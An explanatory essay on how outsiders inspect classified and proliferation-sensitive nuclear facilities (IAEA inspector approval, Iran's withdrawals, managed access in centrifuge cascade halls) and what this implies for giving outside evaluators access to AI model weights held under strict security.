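# Outside inspection of classified and proliferation-sensitive facilities, and its limits as a model for AI model weights

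## Why outside inspection and secrecy conflict

Outside inspection means letting people who do not work for a site's owner come in and check something about it. Restaurants and banks routinely accept it. A much smaller group of sites admits outsiders even though much of what they might see is secret. Examples are uranium enrichment plants and the laboratories and factories that build and maintain nuclear weapons. Governments classify some of these secrets. Others are proliferation-sensitive, meaning that they would help another country build a bomb, and a private company may hold them.

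Any such visit involves a host, the state, operator or company that owns the site and wants to keep its secrets, and an inspector, an outsider with an agreed right to check something there. The inspector needs evidence that the host cannot fake. In practice, that means taking measurements with trusted equipment and choosing what to look at, preferably at a time the host did not pick. The host has to assume that whatever the inspector learns may reach an adversary, because the inspector might be a spy, or might be loyal but keep notes on a laptop that someone else can read. Evidence that is harder to fake, such as a closer look or a raw reading instead of a summary, usually reveals more of the secret.

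Outside inspection and secrecy conflict even when both sides act in good faith. If the host hands over only a summary, the inspector can't tell whether the host is honest, because a cheating host would hand over the same thing. Even an honest inspector has no way to prove that they will keep what they remember private.

Iran is the current example. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had still not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, back into them. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency in 2025 but has not let inspectors in. The agency expressed growing concern about the plant in a confidential report, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian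 enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

Iran gives security reasons for refusing inspections. In a February 2026 reply quoted by the IAEA (2026), it called the normal working of inspections "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations". It has also pointed to a reward that the United States offered for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling". A government has reason to keep inspectors out if it expects their next report to be used to choose targets for attack, or if it is hiding uranium. Without access, inspectors can't tell which reason applies.

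### Three kinds of outside scrutiny

Iran is refusing international inspection. Inspectors who answer to a treaty body check that a state is keeping a promise to other states, in this case not to turn its uranium or plutonium into weapons. Their findings go to foreign governments, some of them hostile to the host, and the host cannot make the inspectors loyal to it.

In domestic oversight of classified programmes, the overseers and the sites they inspect belong to the same country. In the United States, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board examines whether sites that handle weapons material protect their workers and the public from accidents. The Board is independent of the Department of Energy, which runs the sites, but it is part of the same government, and its staff hold security clearances. It advises the Secretary of Energy and reports to Congress. It also indirectly serves people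 who live near the sites, who will never see the files themselves.

Expert reviewers at the national laboratories check whether the science is right. The weapons laboratories employ most of the people who understand warheads in detail, so a government that wants a second opinion has to bring in scientists from elsewhere and clear them to see the data. It might need them, for example, to judge without a test explosion whether an ageing warhead would still work. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that advises the US government, and committees of the National Academies have done much of this work. Their reviews are usually for the agency or congressional committee that requested them.

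A government can vet outsiders and authorise them to see classified information. These cleared reviewers can examine the secret directly, but everyone without a clearance then has to take their word for what they found. Host governments don't normally give international inspectors this kind of clearance, so effort has gone into designing ways to control what those inspectors see.

### Enrichment, and why the machine matters as much as the uranium

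International inspectors meet this problem most often at enrichment plants. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed in a tall, thin cylinder. The slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis a little richer in uranium-235. The machine draws off the richer and poorer gas as separate streams.

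A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so operators pipe many together into a cascade. Each stage sends its more enriched gas forward to the next stage and its less enriched gas back to an earlier one. The room that houses the connected centrifuges is called the cascade hall.

Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons designers typically want about 90 per cent. The step between them is smaller than it looks. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and suppose for simplicity that the plant loses none of the 7. To reach 4 per cent, it has to remove about 825 of the 993 uranium-238 atoms, leaving 175 atoms. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more. By this count, five-sixths of the removal is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power reactor. The same machines can do the rest if the operator feeds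 the enriched gas through again or rearranges the pipes.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets the boundary between low and high enriched uranium at 20 per cent. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium as roughly the amount at which a bomb can no longer be ruled out. The IAEA estimates that, if the other preparations are complete, turning high enriched metal into weapon components takes 7 to 10 days, while starting from low enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months. An inspector at an enrichment plant therefore has to determine how much uranium is there, how enriched it is, and whether anyone has changed how the cascade operates.

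Uranium is fairly easy to inspect because it can be weighed, and if somebody takes some, the accounts should eventually show a gap. The host also has to protect design information, which is knowledge of how a sensitive machine or weapon is built. For a centrifuge, that includes the rotor's dimensions and material and the bearings that keep it stable. Copying a drawing leaves no gap in any account, and whoever has the drawing can keep building plants as long as they can get parts. Pakistan's enrichment programme drew on centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to other countries. The host therefore wants the inspector to check the uranium and learn nothing about the machines, although both are in the same hall.

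The IAEA uses "design information" more broadly, to mean the description of a whole facility, covering its layout, the quantity and flow of nuclear material, and the features that contain it. Inspectors need some of this to decide where to measure. Most of it reveals little about how a rotor works, but the two kinds of knowledge overlap, and the agency's agreements allow for that.

### What the IAEA has a right to check

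The IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, lets it apply safeguards (its term for the technical means of verifying a state's undertakings) to things it has helped to supply and, when states ask, to their other nuclear activities. The agency has no general power to enter nuclear plants. States make most requests for safeguards because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Every other party promises to accept safeguards and not to acquire nuclear weapons.

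A state of the second sort signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on a 1971 model text known as INFCIRC/153. The agreement covers all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities, for the sole purpose of verifying that none goes to nuclear explosives. The model text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, provides for both inspection and secrecy. The state keeps accounts of its material, and the agency checks them with "independent measurements and observations". But the agency must also take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and it may require only the minimum information it needs to do the job. If a state regards some design information as particularly sensitive, it can keep the documents on its premises, where inspectors can examine them more than once, instead of sending copies to Vienna.

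Under the comprehensive agreements, inspectors in practice concentrated on the places that states had declared. In the early 1990s, the agency learned of undeclared material and activities in states that had such agreements. It responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, INFCIRC/540. States that accept the protocol give the agency more information and wider access, so that it can look for undeclared material and activities as well as check what was declared. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025, and 144 of them also had an additional protocol.

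No treaty requires the five nuclear-weapon states to accept these inspections, but each has signed a voluntary offer agreement. The state lists civilian facilities or material that it is willing to open to inspection, and the IAEA picks from the list. According to the IAEA's glossary, one motive was to calm fears that inspections would put the nuclear industries of other states at a commercial disadvantage. Voluntary offers don't cover weapons programmes. Even under a comprehensive agreement, a state may take material out of safeguards while it is in a permitted military use such as submarine propulsion.

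This limits how far the IAEA can serve as a model. Its routine work shows how outsiders can check a plant with sensitive machines, but offers much less experience of checking a nuclear weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which inspection is meant to uphold, is also a legal obstacle. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make a bomb, so a host could be breaking the treaty if it let an international inspector learn how a warhead works.

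### Model weights and who gets to look inside

Artificial intelligence companies now have a secret that outsiders want to examine, the weights of their models. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights from theft, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, adds that a thief can remove the safety training.

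AI models also involve something like design information. The methods that make a model good may come down to a few lines of code, as Thiergart points out, and an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it, according to RAND. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes them easier to guard.

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on the access they get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

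- **Black-box access** lets an evaluator put questions to the model and read the answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the internals, such as some of the activations (the values that pass through the model as it works) or the probabilities it gives to possible next words.
- **White-box access** opens the whole system, including the ability to train it further and see what changes.

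Usage of terms like "grey-box" isn't settled. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means having a deployed system's logs and instructions but not the model's internals. In that paper, the typical white-box investigator is the company that owns the model, and the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after something has gone wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes most current third-party evaluations as black-box.

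The case for deeper access is that a model may have a dangerous ability that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators who can work with the model's internals are less likely to overlook it. They acknowledge that even the probabilities available at the grey-box level can be enough to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They think companies can probably manage these risks, partly with interfaces that let a researcher run tools on the internals without holding the weights, and partly with practices from other industries, such as escorts, on-site reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. Those measures seem plausible protection against a careless or dishonest evaluator, but they are less clearly enough against a foreign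 intelligence service that targets the evaluator.

RAND's scale for protecting weights starts from the attacker. Each of its five security levels takes over the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, a log of visitors |
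| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Thiergart also said it was an open research question whether a company could keep serving a model to users at SL5.

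An outside researcher is hard to accommodate in this scheme. RAND's measures for SL4, which SL5 inherits, include "preventing third-party access", and its list of ways a spy might reach the weights includes "organizationally approved access" along with bribes and extortion. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people could be authorised to access the weights. Some thought security impossible unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. On the stricter view, a visiting team of five would be a large addition. But RAND's benchmark for SL5 is protection equivalent to that of Top Secret compartmented information, and the US government lets vetted outsiders see such material when it wants their judgement.

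Several researchers have proposed adapting nuclear verification methods for AI. The hard question is whether outside researchers can get deep access to weights held at SL5, meaning they can run their own experiments on the model's internals, without giving them or anyone who has compromised them a way to take a copy.

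## Who is allowed to inspect

Governments have two main ways of deciding which outsiders to admit. A state accepts or rejects a proposed IAEA inspector based on a name and a short description. When scientists and officials review its own weapons programme, a government investigates their backgrounds before granting them security clearances.

### How a state approves an inspector

IAEA inspectors work for the agency and come from many of its member states, but they can't inspect in a country until its government has accepted them individually. Teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) state the rule as "inspectors are approved by the inspected". The rule is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Agency's Inspectors*, a set of IAEA rules from 1961, gave a state 30 days to accept or refuse a proposed inspector.

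INFCIRC/153, the model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, sets out the procedure in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists:

1. The agency's Director General sends the state the official's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, with any other relevant particulars.
2. The state replies within 30 days, accepting or refusing.
3. If the state accepts, the Director General may designate the official as an inspector for that state.
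4. The state issues a visa, if the inspector needs one, as quickly as possible.
5. Before each announced inspection, the agency tells the state which inspectors are coming.

A state doesn't have to give a reason for refusing an inspector. It is supposed to answer within 30 days, but the agency can't treat silence as consent. The state can also withdraw its acceptance of an inspector at any time, and the agency then has to propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the 35 countries that oversee the agency. The Board may call on the state to act. If the Board finds that the agency can no longer verify that nuclear material is staying in peaceful use, it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

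Article 11 of the Model Additional Protocol, as reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, reverses the default so that a state accepts an inspector unless it objects. The agency notifies the state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, and the state has three months to object, starting seven days after the agency sends the letter by registered mail. The state then has one month to issue any visa the inspector needs, valid for at least a year and for repeated visits. A state can therefore keep a new inspector out for about four months without objecting. After that it has to refuse openly, which it remains free to do, and it can still ask the agency to withdraw an inspector later.

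### Iran's withdrawals in 2023

Iran stopped applying its additional protocol in February 2021, so the older procedure applied when it withdrew its approval of several inspectors on 16 September 2023, soon after doing the same to another experienced inspector. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said the same day that this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country (*IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, 2023). He described them as having "unique knowledge in enrichment technology".

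A diplomatic source told AFP that the move affected eight top inspectors, some of them French and German. If both figures are right, the core group numbered about two dozen. Many other inspectors were still approved to work in Iran. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports 122 designated inspectors two years later, and eight would be about one in fifteen of that number. But the agency lost people who knew the particular plants. An inspector who has inspected the same enrichment plant for years may notice a change that a newcomer would miss.

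Iran justified removing the inspectors mainly by their governments' conduct rather than their own. Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in October that they came from three European countries that "regularly demonstrated harsh political behaviors", according to a press report quoted in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). A Vienna-based diplomat quoted by Dawn (2023) said Iran had removed all the French and German members of the inspection team, which already had no American or British members. *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (Davenport, 2023) reports that Eslami also accused the inspectors themselves of having "politically oriented agendas", but none of these accounts includes evidence for that charge.

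The agency conceded that Iran had the formal right to dismiss inspectors, but Grossi called its use of that right disproportionate and unprecedented. In the agency's view, dismissing inspectors because of what their governments had said made its technical work subject to other countries' politics. Grossi wrote to Eslami on 31 October that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections. The Board can take up repeated refusals of inspectors if they would impede inspections. Eslami answered that the argument lacked "any legal basis". Iran Daily reported that Iran's foreign ministry had already called the withdrawals an exercise of sovereign rights under Article 9 of the country's safeguards agreement.

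Iran had a fair case on the wording alone. The model text lets a state object to an existing inspector at any time and provides for Board action only when repeated refusals would impede inspections. Iran could also say that the agency was free to propose replacements, but a replacement with a similar grade may know much less about centrifuges.

The Board took no action at its November 2023 meeting, according to Davenport. On 5 June 2024 it called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals, and Eslami refused in a letter dated the next day. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) records one concession by Iran, which agreed in November 2024, 14 months after the withdrawals, to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors.

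States can also keep agency officials out less conspicuously, by denying them visas. A joint statement to the Board, published by the UK government, complained that Iran was doing this as well as withdrawing designations. A state can also refuse to let approved inspectors into a site. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July 2025, after the bombing of its nuclear facilities. Murphy reported that inspectors got into only one Iranian site, the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, in the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting.

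### How the United States clears a reviewer

American law has a separate category for nuclear secrets, called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified or moved out of the category. It can cover information about centrifuges as well as warheads. People often call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most other secrets are protected only after an official decides they need to be.

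The Department of Energy issues two clearances for this material. A Q clearance makes its holder eligible for access to Restricted Data up to Top Secret. An L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, the lowest, but it also covers some other kinds of classified information up to Secret.

To apply for a clearance, a person needs an agency or contractor to sponsor them for a particular job. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers and, for a Q clearance, interview people who know the applicant. Officials then weigh the results against published guidelines, which cover matters including allegiance to the United States and vulnerability to foreign pressure. After that, ongoing automated checks flag problems such as an arrest or a large unexplained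 debt.

A 2004 law set a target of 60 days on average for the fastest 90 per cent of security clearance decisions across the government, but as recently as 2025, Top Secret cases typically took more than half a year. That would seriously delay a review that has to report within a year, unless the reviewers already hold clearances.

To see a classified file, a person needs both a clearance and an official task that requires the information. Whoever controls the information decides whether the task requires it. For weapons data, the Department of Energy adds numbered "Sigma" categories, each with its own authorisation. Sigma 14, for example, covers weaknesses that could let someone set off a weapon without permission. A few senior officials can also create special access programmes when they judge the ordinary rules too weak for an exceptional threat. Each programme has a list of approved people,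 and even someone with a Top Secret clearance must be on it to get access.

### Why not clear the international inspectors?

One practical obstacle to giving IAEA inspectors the same clearances, and letting them look at whatever they need, is that the United States normally clears only its own citizens, whose records it can check. To investigate an inspector from Brazil or South Korea properly, it would need help from a government that might want to know what the inspector was going to learn. An inspector who works in a dozen countries might also have to satisfy each country's security service.

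The inspector would then owe duties to both sides. IAEA staff may not take instructions from any government, but a cleared person signs a lifelong non-disclosure agreement with the host government, which can prosecute them for breaking it and withdraw the clearance. Other states would have reason to wonder whether such an inspector felt free to report bad news. They might also suspect that the host had cleared only inspectors it found convenient, and the host could cite confidential security grounds if asked.

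Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a further obstacle to inspecting nuclear weapons. Showing somebody a warhead drawing doesn't break its ban on transferring nuclear weapons, but the nuclear-weapon states also promise not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" non-nuclear-weapon states to make them. That promise concerns states, while an inspector is an individual working for an international body. A cautious government lawyer would not want to rely on this distinction, because inspectors eventually go home to their own countries, and most IAEA members are non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article II, those states have promised not to seek or receive help in making nuclear weapons, so the inspector's own government has a reason to be careful too.

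Vetting doesn't solve this problem. It may show that an inspector is honest and discreet, but the treaty makes no exception for honest recipients. A host would have to argue that it disclosed too little to help anyone build a bomb. That might be true of a single yes-or-no answer, but it is much harder to argue about a design.

Article I is a smaller obstacle at enrichment plants. Countries can share centrifuge technology for peaceful purposes. Germany and the Netherlands, which are not nuclear-weapon states, own and run enrichment plants with Britain through the company Urenco. The barriers at these plants are mostly national secrecy laws, export controls and commercial interest.

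One way round Article I is to use inspectors from countries that already have nuclear weapons. After South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, the IAEA added weapons experts from nuclear-weapon states to its team. But South Africa had given up its weapons and had good reason to prove it. The United States would be far less willing to let Russian or Chinese experts study warheads it still deploys. If it admitted only British experts, other countries would have to rely on the findings of a close ally with which the United States has shared weapons information under a special agreement since 1958.

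### What each method costs

A veto lets a host state keep out the inspectors most able to catch it cheating. Those inspectors could also learn the most about its machines, so an honest host might also object to them, and the agency can't tell from the objection whether the host is honest. But if the agency could overrule objections, states would lose their protection against an inspector who really was working for a foreign intelligence service. American use of the UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence in the 1990s did much to increase that fear.

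Requiring a security clearance excludes most foreigners and can exclude citizens with close relatives abroad. Other experts may not apply because they don't want the government to investigate their private lives or have a say over what they publish. Many of the remaining experts learned the subject inside the weapons programme and may share its assumptions. They can still be severe critics, but a reviewer whose career depends on a clearance has a reason to avoid annoying the agency that issues it.

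The best-known case of an adviser losing clearance is J. Robert Oppenheimer's. He directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory and later advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance, after proceedings in which that advice was among the charges. The Department of Energy vacated the decision in 2022, calling the process flawed. Even rare cases like this can make reviewers wary of giving unwelcome advice. The law can provide some protection by giving an oversight body its own right to information, so that its members don't depend on the goodwill of the office they are reviewing.

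Neither method stops an accepted person from leaking. Klaus Fuchs arrived at Los Alamos with the British wartime mission, whose members the Americans admitted on Britain's assurance that it had vetted them. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Vetting is based on a person's past, and it can miss a concealed loyalty or a later change of mind.

The power to remove inspectors does not prevent carelessness either. After an inspection at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant on 14 May 2025, inspectors took some pages of a facility description back to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's workspace at the plant. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), this was an oversight, the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security, and the agency returned them on 26 May. Iran withdrew its approval of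 the two inspectors involved, which the agency called unjustified because, in its view, nobody had breached confidentiality. Iran had a stronger case than in 2023, because these two inspectors had broken a rule about where papers belonged. Still, the pages had been outside Iran's control for 12 days, and removing the inspectors could not change that.

### Vetting and limits together

The reply to these objections is that hosts don't have to rely on vetting alone. Vetting lowers the chance that a visitor will leak, and limiting what the visitor sees reduces the damage if they do. A host that can hide its most valuable secrets can accept the risk of admitting people it knows little about.

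In international nuclear inspections, a state may generally send its own representatives to accompany inspectors, as long as they don't delay or impede the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency may pass specific findings only to its Board and to staff who need them for their duties. Under the additional protocol, a state can also ask for managed access, which keeps agreed secrets hidden while still letting inspectors answer their question.

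The United States relies on such limits even though it has one of the world's most elaborate clearance systems. When the government was preparing to submit its additional protocol to the Senate, the State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) included a side arrangement listing some of the measures the government intended to use to protect sensitive information during IAEA visits.

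However, the choice of inspector matters more when access is limited. An inspector with full access to a plant can make up for inexperience by looking at everything, but one who gets only a short, partial view has to know what a normal plant looks like and which small differences matter. The more a host restricts access, the more it can weaken an inspection by rejecting the few people who could interpret what they see.

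## What inspectors are allowed to see

Inspectors can do much of their work at a centrifuge plant without seeing a centrifuge. Uranium hexafluoride arrives and leaves in steel cylinders, which inspectors can weigh and sample, comparing the results with the operator's accounts. These checks don't show whether someone has rearranged the pipes in the cascade hall to make highly enriched uranium. Inspectors asked to enter the hall to check, but the owners of the technology were reluctant to let them in. The arrangement they reached in the early 1980s is the most complete working example of managed access, although treaties did not use the term until the 1990s.

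### Negotiating a way into the cascade hall

Demetrius Perricos, a former senior IAEA inspector, recalled an early confrontation at Almelo, the Dutch enrichment plant, where the operators refused to let one of his inspectors in. He complained that inspectors who stay outside can't assure anyone that the operator has diverted nothing, or that it is enriching uranium only as far as it claims. His account appears in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL).

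In *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, Walker (2017) found from government documents that disputes of this kind had held up a standard approach to centrifuge plants for more than a decade. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology began a joint project to settle the matter with inspectors from the IAEA and from Euratom, which runs Europe's own nuclear inspections. The countries were the United States, Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands.

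The six disagreed about the purpose of inspections. West Germany and Japan differed with the United States over whether safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty should deal with undeclared material. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, the partners in Urenco, tried to form a common position and sometimes failed. By late 1981, according to Walker, the British and German governments feared that the Dutch would make a separate agreement with the inspectors about Almelo.

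The American delegation had to consider its own plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, considered 290 combinations of instrument, purpose, location and procedure for inspecting the plant's process buildings, and narrowed them to ten candidate strategies. Several would have kept inspectors off the cascade floor most of the time. Radiation detectors could be mounted on the roof or the overhead crane, or pointed in through openings in the wall. Plant workers could also carry the inspectors' sealed instruments around the hall while the inspectors waited outside. The inspectors would then need to give little or no notice, because the plant would not have to hide anything before they arrived.

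Gordon and colleagues rejected the idea of having a plant employee carry a video camera to places the inspectors chose, because the employee could misrepresent where the camera was. Fixed instruments were easier to trust because an inspector could verify their position. Checking the layout of the pipes by eye required someone inside the plant, and an inspector who relied on that alone would have to go in often.

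By March 1983 the project had agreed on limited-frequency unannounced access, or LFUA. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) summarises the terms. Operators would let inspectors into the cascade hall within two hours of a request, which could come during a routine inspection or when none was scheduled. For plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the project expected 4 to 12 visits a year inside the cascade areas and 12 to 15 outside them. Separative work measures the effort of enriching uranium, and 1,000 tonnes of it will supply roughly eight large power reactors for a year.

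Because visits are few, a spy posing as an inspector has few chances to study the machines. The visits are also unpredictable, so an operator who rearranges a cascade can't be sure of having time to put it back, though the chance of catching a cheat also depends on how long the cheating lasts. Menzel reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, which is based on the project's own text, that the project judged this the best solution for commercial plants in countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

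All six governments agreed to use the approach at their plants, even Britain and the United States, which as nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept inspections. Equal treatment mattered because the owners were commercial rivals, and none wanted to show inspectors more than its competitors did.

The agreement dealt with an operator who makes highly enriched uranium or diverts declared material, but not with one who brings in undeclared uranium, enriches it to the plant's normal level and takes it away again. An inspector in the hall during such a run might find only normal piping and gas at the normal enrichment. The product would be valuable to a weapons programme. Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues (2009), in *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay*, note that a secret plant that started with it could be smaller and easier to hide, because much of the enrichment work would already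 be done. The IAEA did not take up the problem in earnest until 2005.

### Inside the cascade hall

*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how these visits work. The IAEA tells the national authorities that it wants to enter the hall, and typically asks to be inside within two hours. The operator can use that time to put away loose components and find escorts, but it is much less likely to have time to reconnect a whole cascade. Some countries don't accept visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, so a dishonest operator there knows that no inspectors will come at those times.

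To spot changes in the hall, inspectors compare it with albums of reference photographs. Because the photographs contain sensitive design information, the albums normally stay at the plant, in a secure enclosure that bears the seals of both the IAEA and the national authority. If either side opens the enclosure alone, the other will find its seal broken. This assures the host that the photographs haven't left the site, and the inspectors that nobody has replaced them with pictures of an altered hall.

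The plant's operator can also decide in advance where inspectors will walk. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) suggests fixed routes that let inspectors see the necessary piping while keeping proprietary technology out of sight. It also advises designers to put sampling points within inspectors' reach and keep the hall uncluttered. Durst and colleagues recommend running the main pipes overhead in clear view, or under the floor beneath hatches that inspectors can open, with labels or colours to show what each pipe carries.

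Along the route, inspectors look for equipment, even an added valve, that could feed uranium into the cascades or withdraw it without the operator recording it. They also look for pipes that leave the area but don't appear in the plans. They trace the header pipes, which carry gas to and from whole cascades, to see whether anyone has connected cascades in series to enrich the gas further.

Inspectors can also measure the gas inside the pipes, since it may be too highly enriched even if the pipes look right. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, the Hexapartite project settled on a go/no-go test to establish that the product gas is enriched to below 20 per cent. One portable instrument does this from outside the pipe. Inspectors don't need a precise figure to rule out highly enriched uranium, and such a figure could help a competitor work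 out how well the plant performs.

Since 1996 inspectors have also wiped surfaces in cascade halls and sent the cloths for analysis. Tiny particles of uranium escape from equipment and settle nearby, and a laboratory can measure how enriched they are. This makes it harder to hide past production, because an operator who restores the pipes before a visit still has to remove the particles. The IAEA's internal criteria also allow inspectors to sample the gas in the hall, but Durst and colleagues report that this seldom happens.

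Durst and colleagues stress that the IAEA doesn't need to verify the internal details of centrifuge rotors, bearings, scoops (the tubes that draw gas out of the rotor) or housings. The arrangement of the pipes and the enrichment of the gas can show whether the plant is making highly enriched uranium, whatever is inside the machines.

An inspector who can't examine the machines has trouble telling how much they can produce, and an operator might understate it. In 2006, Boyer and colleagues worked through an example in which a plant of 1,000 tonnes secretly devotes the equivalent of a fifth of its capacity to undeclared work. In 19 days it would make low enriched uranium containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount whose diversion the IAEA aims to detect.

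### Why covers come last

The IAEA discourages hosts from hiding their machines behind curtains. Under its 2019 guidance, a plant may consider curtains or covers only where restricting access to the location wouldn't adequately protect the information.

There are good reasons to prefer a restricted route to curtains. An operator can plan the route before the plant is built, and inspectors can visit during construction and judge whether the route will show them enough. A curtain can go up at any time, and it can hide a new valve as easily as a bearing. An inspector who finds a larger curtain than last time has to argue about it on the spot, in front of the operator's staff. But some machines stand so close to the pipes that any route showing the pipes would also show the machines. In those places, inspectors may see more if the operator puts a small cover over the machines than if it locks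 them out.

States can keep their most sensitive plans at the plant, as they can with the photographs. The IAEA advises owners to identify such documents early and agree how inspectors will consult them, for example by storing them under both IAEA and state seals. This means inspectors can't study a drawing at leisure or show it to colleagues who haven't travelled to the plant.

Better instruments can expose more of what the host needs to protect. In newer plants, inspectors have used a laser scanner that builds a three-dimensional image of a room so that a computer can find changes a person would miss. Durst and colleagues note that these images capture intricate design details, so the host has to control the scanner's data as carefully as the photographs.

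### Limiting what the plant's data reveal

Inspectors can also monitor a plant through its instruments, which lets the host manage how much detail they get. They have monitored France's Georges Besse II, one of the largest centrifuge plants in the world, this way since November 2020. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that records the weight of the cylinders connected to the cascades. Feed cylinders get lighter as the plant draws gas from them, while others get heavier as they fill with enriched or depleted uranium. If the amounts don't balance, some uranium is entering or leaving unrecorded. This check helps close the gap that the Hexapartite project left.

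The inspectors' computers receive readings from the scales through the operator's equipment, which passes one on every ten minutes. The parties limited the frequency so that the data would not reveal commercial information or sensitive details of the centrifuge technology. The operator also worried that malicious code might travel from the inspectors' system into the plant's controls, so the data pass through a one-way device.

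The IAEA has cut the person-days it spends inspecting the plant by 60 per cent, though Euratom has not reduced its own inspection effort. Vial and colleagues work for the inspectorates and a French Euratom committee, so they are assessing a system that their own side built. They don't regard the system as a replacement for visits. Unannounced visits to the cascade hall continue, partly because inspectors need to check that the readings, which come from the operator's equipment, are genuine. On these visits they compare the feed stations in use with the recorded data, take samples from the header pipes and look around the hall as they did before.

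### The dispute at Resende

The Hexapartite countries had designed the two-hour rule for their own plants. Brazil had not taken part, and in 2004 it was about to start up a new plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges its navy had designed. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that the negotiations over inspecting the plant were tense. The IAEA wanted a full view inside the cascade hall, and Brazil wanted to cover its equipment.

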